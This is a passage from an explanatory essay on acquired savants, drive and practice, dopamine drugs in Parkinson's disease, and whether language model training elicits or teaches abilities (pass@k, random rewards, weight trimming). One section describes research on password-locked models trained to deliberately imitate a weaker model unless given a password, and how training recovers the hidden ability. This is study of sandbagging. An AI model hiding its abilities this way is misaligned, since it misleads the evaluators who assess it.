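
All these experiments looked for an improvement within minutes, because releasing an existing ability should have a rapid effect. Stimulation might also change how well people learn. Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, taught people a set of invented number symbols over six days while passing a current through their parietal lobes. The current helped or hindered them in learning to use the symbols automatically, depending on its direction.

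The researchers had invented these symbols, so nobody could have had latent knowledge of them. Any benefit had to be in learning, as in the proposed test with an invented calendar. An injury with a similar effect could leave someone with a new talent after some months of practice, without having released any latent ability at the outset.

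## Drive, practice and earlier talent as explanations

A brain injury can change what a person wants to do as well as what they can do. According to the main rival to the latent-capacity hypothesis, the damage creates an urge to paint, write or play music, and the person then spends thousands of hours doing it. On this account, the skill comes from that practice, together with ordinary or unnoticed talent.

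There is good evidence that brain damage and drugs can create such an urge. It is less certain that the urge and the practice are enough to explain the skill, because researchers have rarely measured how good people were at the start and how much they improved.

### What the two accounts predict

Good first attempts would suggest a ready-made skill, while poor ones followed by gradual improvement would suggest practice. The practice account also predicts that people will feel driven, since few adults would otherwise practise enough, and that those with earlier training or aptitude will get further than others. The skill they take up should depend on their surroundings, such as whether they have a piano at home or a spouse who encourages them, as Patrick's wife encouraged his hats. If the damage releases skills directly, some people should have a skill they have no wish to use.

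Most of the well-known acquired savants felt driven, but this is weaker evidence for the practice account than it seems. Someone who could suddenly draw well but had no urge to draw might never discover the ability, so such cases might go unreported. The damage could also release a skill and an urge together. Gradual improvement, like that of Miller's businessman over ten years, is better evidence for practice.

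### How quickly the hours add up

A person who paints six hours every day will have painted for 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 hours after two years. Six hours is realistic, since many of the new artists in Friedberg's study worked for many hours a day. The table compares this total with that of a hobbyist who paints three hours a week.

| Time since the person began | Hours at six a day | Time the hobbyist would need |
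| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 42 | 14 weeks |
| One month | 180 | Just over a year |
| Six months | About 1,100 | 7 years |
| Two years | 4,380 | 28 years |

An obsession with one subject gives a person a lot of practice at the work other people will see, although practice does not always bring improvement. Chatterjee (2006) describes Magnani, a San Francisco painter who had a feverish illness at 31, probably a brain infection. Afterwards he painted hundreds of realistic scenes of Pontito, the Italian town where he grew up, and no other subject. Someone who has painted the same streets hundreds of times may paint them very well but have only ordinary skill with other subjects.

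Earlier training can also make a change look more sudden than it is. The American artist Katherine Sherwood had a major stroke in 1997, when she was 44, and her work later became more successful. Some writers credited changes in her brain. In an article quoted in Neuroskeptic's *How A Stroke Changed Katherine Sherwood's Art* (2012), she recalls that her artist friends "vehemently disagreed" and pointed to her 20 years of painting before the stroke and all the time she had to paint while she recovered. Sherwood herself doesn't claim to know who is right.

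### People who could not stop

Tommy McHugh, the Liverpool builder in Treffert's registry, is the best-known example of an urge to make art after a brain haemorrhage. According to Giles (2004), in *Change of Mind*, he had used heroin, been to prison for violent offences and had no earlier interest in art. Three years after the haemorrhage, he spent almost all his time painting, sculpting and writing poetry. Mark Lythgoe, a neuroscientist at University College London, published the case in 2005, using the words "obsessive" and "prolific" in the title to describe his output.

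Nobody could say exactly what had changed in McHugh's brain. Surgeons had stopped the bleeding with a metal clip, which made an MRI scan unsafe, and the less sensitive CT scans looked normal. His IQ was in the normal range, but he had trouble switching between trains of thought. When a psychologist asked him to list furniture and then animals, he went on naming lamps and sofas. People with frontal lobe damage often have this problem. It may help explain his output, since a person who finds it hard to switch tasks tends to stay with the current one.

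McHugh's case is good evidence for a new compulsion but weak evidence for a released skill. Giles and Lythgoe describe how much art he made and how he felt about it, but neither compares his first pictures with later ones. McHugh also met artists without brain damage who told him they had the same compulsions, so an injury is only one way to acquire them.

The woman whose nerve pain changed with the colours she used had a similar urge. *De novo artistic activity following insular–SII ischemia* (Thomas-Anterion, Creac'h and colleagues, 2010) calls it "hyperpainting" and reports that it came in episodes. Her stroke had damaged the left insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, and a neighbouring area that processes touch. It also changed how she felt emotions. She scored normally on neuropsychological tests, as de Souza and colleagues note, so she had no general loss of self-control that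 could explain the painting. Cold colours made her pain worse, so she was probably not just enjoying a new hobby.

The International Association for the Study of Pain's blog post *It hurts to be blue* suggests that the damaged left side of the patient's brain stopped inhibiting the right parietal lobe "and 'hey presto' she became an artist". That explanation goes well beyond the evidence. Thomas-Anterion and colleagues themselves propose that signals for emotion, pain, temperature and motivation became mixed during her recovery. This could explain why she wanted to paint, without assuming that the injury released artistic skill.

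### Drive as a separate ingredient

Alice Flaherty, a neurologist at Harvard, put drive at the centre of a general theory of creativity. Flaherty's *Frontotemporal and dopaminergic control of idea generation and creative drive* (2005) divides the work among three systems:

1. The temporal lobes affect how many ideas a person has. Changes there often increase the number, sometimes at the expense of quality.
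2. The frontal lobes judge ideas. Damage there may reduce the number, partly because the person judges them too rigidly.
3. The limbic system, a set of deeper regions involved in emotion and reward, supplies the drive. It depends on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another.

Flaherty holds that the frontal and temporal lobes inhibit each other, so her theory includes disinhibition. But in her account, the damage releases a flow of ideas and a wish to act on them. She treats skill as separate and more dependent on other parts of the cortex, and argues that drive is more closely related than skill to successful creative work. This may be true among people who already have some skill, but it would not follow that a strong enough urge can make anyone an accomplished painter.

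Flaherty's main example is hypergraphia, a compulsion to write that sometimes accompanies temporal lobe epilepsy. She had it herself after her premature twins died, and says in Harvard Magazine's *Authorial Synapses* that it can create writers who are "extraordinarily motivated". People with hypergraphia include great novelists, but also diarists whose writing would not interest anyone else.

Compulsive writing also occurs in dementia. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* found hypergraphia together with repetitive puzzles and card games, particularly in patients with the semantic variant of FTD. These habits were associated with tissue loss in the anterior temporal lobes, more on the left than the right. Treffert and Miller think that roughly this pattern of damage releases the visual system. An unusually active visual system would not explain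 compulsive writing or card playing, but a general increase in drive or difficulty stopping would explain both these habits and painting.

The most direct evidence from brain scans comes from a form of FTD that mainly affects the right anterior temporal lobe. An international group of experts found that 78% of patients with this form develop an intense focus on fixed interests early in the disease. For *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy*, Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) scanned 22 such patients and 48 healthy people at rest. In the patients, activity in part of the right frontal lobe correlated more closely with activity in a nearby parietal area that helps sustain attention than it did in the healthy people. The disease had largely spared both areas.

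Four researchers then scored each patient's focus from clinical notes. A patient with no fixed interest got 0. For the others, they multiplied 1 or 2 points for the variety of interests by 1 or 2 points for their frequency. Patients with a stronger connection tended to have higher scores (r = 0.63), so the connection accounted for about 40% of the variation. The scale is crude, because someone who wrote for nine hours a day got no more for frequency than someone who wrote briefly every day. The analysis that found the difference between patients and healthy people also did not correct for the number of places searched.

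Didic and colleagues overstate this result when they call it "an experimental confirmation" of paradoxical functional facilitation. Ulugut's group observed only a correlation, and spending all day on one activity might itself strengthen the connection. Kapur's term also refers to improved performance, whereas the patients' visual and spatial skills were only normal. The study does support the idea that damage in one place can accompany a stronger focus on an activity. If 78% of these patients develop such a focus, but only a few per cent of people with FTD take up art, the focus must usually be on something else. Earlier interests and what is available to the patient could determine the activity.

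### Changing the dose in Parkinson's disease

Treatment for Parkinson's disease comes closest to an experiment on drive, because doctors can raise and lower the dose of drugs that affect motivation. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which is important for movement and motivation. Patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Agonists act more selectively on the reward system than levodopa does, and some people who take them begin to gamble or shop compulsively, while others begin to make art.

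Lhommée, Batir and colleagues (2014), in *Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity*, looked at 76 patients with Parkinson's disease who received deep brain stimulation in Grenoble, France. The implanted electrodes relieve movement symptoms, so patients need less medication. Before the operation, 11 of the patients felt driven to make art. Six had started while on dopamine drugs, and the drugs had greatly increased an existing habit in the other five. They painted, sculpted and wrote poems and stories, and one wrote a history book.

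Lhommée and colleagues compared these 11 artistic patients with 22 patients who had surgery just before or after them. Both groups took about the same total amount of dopamine medication, but the artistic patients took more of it as agonists. They were also more active at night, less apathetic and keener on hobbies in general. The drugs therefore seem to have increased their drive for many activities, as the rival account predicts.

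After surgery, doctors cut the patients' medication by 68.6% on average. A year later, only one of the 11 still met the study's threshold for creative behaviour. Across all 33 patients, those with larger cuts in agonists tended to have larger falls in creativity (a rank correlation of 0.47).

This is strong evidence that the urge depended on the drugs, but every patient had the operation as well as the cut in medication, and no comparison group had the operation while staying on the full dose. Lhommée and colleagues also selected the artistic patients when their activity was high, so some decline was likely anyway.

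The fall does not show that the patients lost a skill, because the rating scale measures departures from a person's usual habits. A high score required a driven, time-consuming preoccupation with art, so someone who went on painting calmly on Sundays could score zero. Nobody reported asking for a drawing from the ten patients who had stopped, which would have shown whether they could still draw.

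One woman had drawn and painted since adolescence. On a high dose of an agonist and levodopa, she began to paint all day and often all night, covering the walls, the furniture and the washing machine. She ended up in hospital, and later had the brain operation, which allowed doctors to reduce her medication. For a long time afterwards she did not dare to paint because she feared the addiction would return. She now mostly sculpts, and says her creativity is once again "a pleasure, which upsets no-one". An observer could have mistaken her long break from painting for a loss of ability.

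Such urges are also less rare than savant skills. Six of the 76 patients, or about 8%, were new to art, compared with about 1% in Friedberg's study of dementia. The Grenoble patients were relatively young and took high doses, and the clinic asked all of them about creative activity. *Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson's disease* (Heldmann et al., 2024) describes another series, which includes 21 people who took up art or other creative hobbies after starting dopamine drugs. One had restless legs syndrome instead of Parkinson's disease. That condition does not destroy brain tissue as Parkinson's does, so the drug alone may have been enough.

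### More art, but better ideas?

If dopamine drugs released a hidden creative ability, patients who take up art should do well on tests of original thinking. The results are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Dopaminergic Treatment on Creative Expression in Parkinson's Disease* (Marafioti, Culicetto and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven studies. In one, Canesi and colleagues gave a short form of the Torrance test to five groups of 12 people, including patients who had become artistic after their diagnosis, professional artists with and without the disease, and healthy people who were not artists. The professionals scored highest whether or not they had Parkinson's disease, and scores were unrelated to drug dose.

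Lhommée and colleagues report that the newly artistic patients did no better on the test than healthy people who made no art, and they take this as a reason to doubt the test. But the test distinguished the professionals, so it must measure something relevant to art. A simpler explanation is that the new artists produced a lot without having unusually original ideas. However, with only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

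A 2014 study by Faust-Socher and colleagues fits the latent-capacity hypothesis better. In it, 27 patients on dopamine drugs did better than 27 healthy people on tests that require many varied ideas, and this advantage was unrelated to problems with impulse control. However, Heldmann's group found that the ideas of 20 treated patients were less original than those of 20 healthy people. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the drugs, because the patients also had the disease.

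Testing the same people with and without medication avoids this problem. Salvi and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving* and found no improvement in creative thinking. They warn that compulsive "artistic-like" behaviour can be mistaken for creativity. In *Dopamine Modulates Option Generation for Behavior*, patients on medication and healthy people given an agonist produced more options in a task that required different paths, but the options were less distinctive on average. Anyone who produces more options will tend to produce more similar ones, so this result does not mean that dopamine makes people unoriginal. It suggests that the drugs affect quantity more reliably than originality.

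Marafioti and colleagues conclude that the drugs may amplify creative inclinations that people already have. This fits the five patients in Grenoble who were making art before treatment. For it to explain the six who were not, they must have had an inclination that nobody had noticed, which is hard to test.

None of these studies tracked whether patients' work improved with more hours of practice. They are good evidence that a change in brain chemistry can produce an urge to make art, but only indirect evidence that the urge and practice together produce skill.

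### Skills reported within days

Practice cannot explain a high level of skill on the first day, so Amato's story is the most serious challenge to the rival account. But the evidence for the timing in his case, as in Serrell's, is recollection.

Naama Mayseless and colleagues studied a case with clearer dates, that of a 46-year-old accountant with no training in art who had a haemorrhage on the left side of his brain. He started drawing while still in hospital and later made several paintings a day at home, according to Pacific Standard's *A Blood Clot in the Brain, and an Artist Is Born*. He felt as if he could suddenly see objects "in a different perspective". Over the next eight months, as the blood cleared and his language returned, the urge faded until he felt he could no longer draw. Three years after the haemorrhage, he was making no art.

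Practice alone does not explain this well, because someone who has painted several pictures a day for months should have kept much of what he learned. But the accountant reported feeling that he could not draw, which is different from failing a drawing test. Mayseless and her colleagues think the blood clot had weakened a system that evaluates ideas and rejects poor ones. In support, they cite their scans of 37 other people, in which those with less activity in the corresponding regions while judging originality tended to think more creatively. If they are right, the accountant may have drawn just as well after he recovered but judged the results more harshly.

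The timing evidence for acquired synaesthesia has a similar weakness. Brogaard (2013), in *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia*, argues that the synaesthesia begins soon after a brain injury because dying cells release large amounts of signalling chemicals that over-excite the surrounding tissue. In cats, activity around a small injury returned to normal after about a month. An early onset would fit that period well, but Brogaard also says that researchers studied most cases only several years after the synaesthesia began, so they would have had to rely largely on patients' memories for the date.

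It is reasonable to accept that an urge or an unusual experience can begin within days of a brain injury, but there is much less evidence that an advanced skill can. A patient who starts to draw in hospital has shown an interest. To show that he drew well from the start, someone would have to keep his first drawings and have an artist judge them.

### A released interest and a learned skill

Disinhibition and practice could both be involved. The damage might release an interest, which the person then develops into a skill through practice. Flaherty's theory and Didic's "craving" are both consistent with this, and Miller attributes his patients' skills partly to obsessive practice. On this view, premise 4 is partly right, because the healthy brain was suppressing a wish to paint, though not the skill itself. This would explain why the skills so often come with a compulsion, and why some people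 improve for years after the injury.

This mixed account is weak because it can explain almost anything. Its defenders can attribute slow improvement to practice and fast improvement to unnoticed talent. An unnoticed talent is also very close to a readiness to learn fast, which is one meaning of "latent ability". The two sides then disagree mainly about whether a finished skill existed before the damage, and whether everyone has the talent or only a few people do.

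Parkinson's clinics could test whether practice alone explains new artistic ability. Doctors know in advance when a patient will start taking a dopamine agonist, so they can collect drawings beforehand, which they cannot plan to do before a head injury. They could ask every patient for a few drawings, record how many hours each one later spends on art, and have artists judge all the drawings without knowing when they were made. Because agonists also reduce stiffness and tremor, the comparison group should be patients starting levodopa, which relieves the same symptoms but less often sets off an urge to create. If the agonist group drew better within days, or drew worse as soon as the dose fell, practice could not be the whole explanation.

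## Abilities that language models have but do not show

Researchers can save a language model at any stage of training and test the saved version as often as they like, which nobody can do with a patient's brain before an injury. This lets them study whether further training gave the model an ability or only brought out one it already had. Often the ability was largely there before the further training. Researchers still disagree about what counts as teaching an ability rather than bringing it out, especially in mathematics.

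A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, developers run it on up to trillions of tokens of text. They repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token. This produces a base model, which continues a text but often fails to answer a question properly. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or have it generate answers and reinforce the good ones (reinforcement learning).

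A test score measures only how a model responded to particular questions and instructions. Clearer instructions, a few worked examples or a little training may raise it a lot. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do, unless the model got answers right by chance or was trained on the test questions.

### Having an ability and showing it

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. It is hard to distinguish from teaching, because both raise the model's score and can start from the same low score.

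*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model "exhibits" an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It "possesses" the ability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

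*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes questions that models answered wrongly as originally worded but correctly in at least one paraphrase. Such questions were most common for models of middling ability and less common for the strongest ones. But each paraphrase is another chance to guess right, so some of the correct answers may be luck.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

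Greenblatt's group tested whether training can recover an ability that prompting does not reveal. Few natural examples were known, so they created some by training capable models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

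When a task required a long answer, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one type of problem also unlocked other types, even abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. This suggests that the training removed a general tendency to answer badly rather than restoring each skill separately.

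The method worked less well with poor demonstrations. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model but did not reach their own hidden level. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often still recovered most of the ability.

These models had a complete skill that something blocked, which is what the strongest form of the latent-capacity hypothesis claims about acquired savants. But the researchers had created the block with a fairly short period of training, which may be why a little more training removed it. An ability that a model fails to show for other reasons could be harder to recover. One demonstration may be enough to bring out a hidden ability, but the experiment does not show that every ability that appears after one demonstration was already there.

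### How little training is enough

To make that inference, one needs a measure of how much the training could have added. Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues proposed one in 2025. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, they chose a small number of parameters at random, trained only those, and left the rest of the model alone. They then calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a fully trained one this had closed:

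share of gap recovered = (score after limited training − untrained score) / (fully trained score − untrained score)

For example, if a model scored 40% before training and 80% after full training, a score of 78% with limited training would mean it had recovered 95% of the gap. Donoway and colleagues found that 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%.

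These numbers are tiny for a model with billions of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about one or two sentences of plain text, and 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,500 words. Nobody could explain to a beginner in two sentences how to understand a written passage or answer science questions. If such a small change closes much of the gap, the model must already have had most of what it needed.

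Donoway, now with a partly different group, has since developed a measure based on information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length of a training run as

(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ) − *n* × *L*(final)

Here *L*₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before training on it, *L*₂ is its loss on the second, and so on for all *n* examples. *L*(final) is its average loss on new examples after training. The loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that guesses among four options has *p* = 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits, and a model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0. Three invented cases, each with 2,000 four-option questions, show how this works.

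| Case | Loss during training | Final loss per question | Excess description length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One example is enough to bring out the ability | 2 bits on the first question, then 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| The model guesses for 1,000 questions before it learns the task | 2 bits on each of the first 1,000, then 0 | 0 | 2,000 bits |
| The "right" answers are random | 2 bits on every question | 2 bits | 4,000 − 4,000 = 0 |

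The model ends with a perfect score in both of the first two cases, but it took in a thousand times more information in the second. In a real experiment, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well. Often, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of the model's best performance.

A single example can help a model so much because it may show which of several things the user wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can produce all three, the example only has to indicate which one to give.

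Some of what looks like a gain in ability is just the model learning the test's format. A model may fail at first because it writes its answers in a form the test doesn't accept, and a few examples will fix that. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

Needing little training is also imperfect evidence that a model already had an ability, because some new abilities take little information to specify. The rules for working out the weekday of a date would fit into a few hundred bytes of code, so a small amount of training might in principle supply them. In practice, neural networks usually need many examples to learn even a simple rule, but the inference is safest for broad skills like reading comprehension.

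Researchers can also try to bring out an ability without changing the model's parameters. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found which artificial neurons were most active when a small model read questions on each of 14 subjects. They then amplified those neurons by 20% or 50% in selected layers. Overall accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 32.9%. Accuracy rose by about five points in chemistry and fell by about five in philosophy.

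Pan and colleagues did better with a second, smaller network that set how much to amplify each neuron for each question, raising scores on the same test by between 1.1 and 6.9 points in seven models. But they trained this network on correct answers, and its dimensions imply that it has tens of millions of parameters, far more than the 10,000 or so in Donoway's experiment. It could therefore have learned something new even though the original model stayed the same. The benefits also carried over unevenly to a test of school mathematics, where the changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.6.

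### Right once in a hundred attempts

The main dispute about elicitation concerns reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. The model generates several answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Test scores can rise a lot, and many researchers believed that models were discovering new ways to reason.

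Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost always look incapable of solving it if given only one. But the chance that it gets at least one of 100 attempts right is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The model can be said to have the ability, though it is too unreliable to be of much use unless someone can check the answers.

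Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training might change these rates to 90% and zero. The average score with one attempt then rises from 6% to 45%. With 100 attempts, where one success is enough, the average falls from 93% to 50%, because training has made the model reliable on the first problem, which it could already solve, but the model no longer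 solves the second.

Pass@k is misleading when a model can guess the answer, as the next table shows. The middle column applies to AIME, an American school mathematics contest that researchers often use as a test. Its answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Attempts | Solves the problem 2% of the time | Guesses a number from 0 to 999 | Guesses among four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
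| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 94% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 256 | 99% | 23% | Almost 100% |

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. Even on AIME, random guessing would produce a correct answer to nearly a quarter of the problems within 256 attempts, and a model that guesses only plausible numbers would do better.

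To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some solutions by hand, choosing problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. So guessing does not explain the result, although the hand checks covered few problems.

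The paper also tests distillation, in which a model trains on long worked solutions from a stronger model. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect training that adds new abilities.

Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models with the reinforcement learning methods available in early 2025. They do not claim that reinforcement learning can never add new reasoning, and they left open whether much longer training would give a different result.

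### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, the rewards might not need to be very accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by rewarding answers at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

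Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from the model. Shao's group noticed that the model often wrote its reasoning as computer code, although it could not run the code. It used code in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28.0% of the time.

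The switch to code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have added about eight points. Even using code every time would have added fewer than 12 points, or about half the improvement.

The result also depended heavily on the model. Random rewards did little for models from Meta's Llama family or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, and sometimes made them worse. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out reasoning patterns from pre-training. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they are more cautious and warn of large gains from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

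The Qwen model's training data may instead have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while a Llama model completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from a test published after its release.

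Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On this account, the model would have had latent answers rather than a latent ability to do mathematics.

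The format of the questions was another part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base model did much worse when questions were in the standard chat layout, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has really improved should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

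Researchers still disagree about how random rewards have any effect. Shao and colleagues point to the training algorithm, which limits how much each update can change the probability of a token. They argue that this limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, other researchers think this effect is too small to matter and that random rewards simply do less harm to stronger models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one of the papers in this debate, notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible overlap between the training and test problems in MATH.

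The choice of training questions also affects the results. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reproduced the gains in the Qwen model by giving random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. With 10,000 varied questions from ordinary chats, the gains mostly disappeared. They suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of questions make a model's usual answers more common, which helps if those answers are right. But this explanation does not fit their result for an OLMo model, which solved 86% of a set of school mathematics problems before the training and about 32% after it. If its usual answers had become more common, its score should have gone up.

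### Gains on problems no model had seen

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. The study used copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in training. Even correct rewards hardly helped copies from early in pre-training. With a copy from the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. OLMo's developers then continued training on a smaller, carefully chosen collection of texts. With a copy from soon after this stage began, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

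Test scores alone would not have revealed these differences. Two of the saved copies each scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later copy improved more on average, so the difference must have come from the copies themselves. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens. The score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never went above 23% when they removed it. The instruction probably steered training towards something the model could already do, since it did not teach the model any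 arithmetic.

These gains were real but inconsistent. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs, only four of which reached a high score, and it was the best result from 12 saved copies in that stage. Only three of the 12 copies gained more than ten points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. The best single runs are also a poor guide to what random rewards can do, because identifying them requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of choosing its output. That would be fairly shallow elicitation, but it would still make the model better at arithmetic.

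### Can reinforcement learning add something new?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model cannot learn from a problem it never solves. The algorithm in most of these studies compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are zero, so no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even if a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time.

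Clay and colleagues tried to get around this by giving partial credit. They trained a Qwen model on one AIME problem, which it initially solved about 4% of the time. Rewards for the final answer alone raised the success rate to 10%. When another model also gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution, the success rate rose to 92%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

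The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that is right 4% of the time has about a 98% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, so by Yue's measure it already had the ability. A better test used a version of the model that the researchers had trained not to give the right answer, and which was right 0% of the time. With partial credit, this version learned some of the steps but still never reached the answer. The five steps also came from the correct solution, so the rewards gave the model a good deal of information about how to solve the problem.

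Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, have better evidence of a new ability. They worked in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model made 256 attempts at each training problem, which showed which problems it could solve easily, rarely or not at all.
2. It trained on worked solutions from a teacher model to 20 problems, half of them ones it rarely solved and half ones it had not solved.
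3. It went through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, this raised the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests were AIME contests, so more varied guessing may account for some of the gain.

Whether Cai's group elicited an ability or taught one depends on the measure. The models came to solve problems that they had failed to solve in 256 attempts, which counts as a new ability under pass@k. But they had seen at most 60 worked solutions, and in Greenblatt's experiment even fewer were often enough to bring out an ability that the model certainly had. Cai's models also learned from the rewards in the third step, but 60 examples are still very few for learning to solve contest problems from scratch. Before training,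 the models probably had most of the necessary pieces but had yet to learn to combine them, which is closer to a readiness to learn fast than to a finished skill.

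## Damaging language models, and how far the parallel with brains goes

The closest equivalent to a head injury in a language model is an experiment in which researchers delete or scramble some of its parameters, then test it without further training. Damage usually makes a model worse. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), which includes an audit of 20 earlier studies, reports that models tend to lose their abilities in the same order. But some kinds of damage raise some scores, and practice cannot explain these gains because the model has had no further training.

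### Better answers from a trimmed model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, trimmed models' weight matrices, the large tables of parameters that transform the data as it passes through each layer. Any such matrix *W* equals a sum of simple patterns:

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers that defines a pattern, and each *σ* gives the pattern's strength, with the strongest pattern listed first. Sharma and colleagues kept the strongest patterns in one matrix and deleted the rest.

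They tried this on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using factual questions such as what the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was. The intact model answered 13.1% correctly, and the trimmed one answered 24.0%. They chose the best cut using a fifth of the questions and measured the gain on the rest, so the gain did not come from picking a cut that happened to suit the test questions.

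The largest gains were on facts that appear rarely in the training text. The intact model often answered questions about them with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model on only the weak patterns, it sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right kind. They suggest that the strong and weak patterns favoured different answers, and that this conflict led the model to give a common word instead of either.

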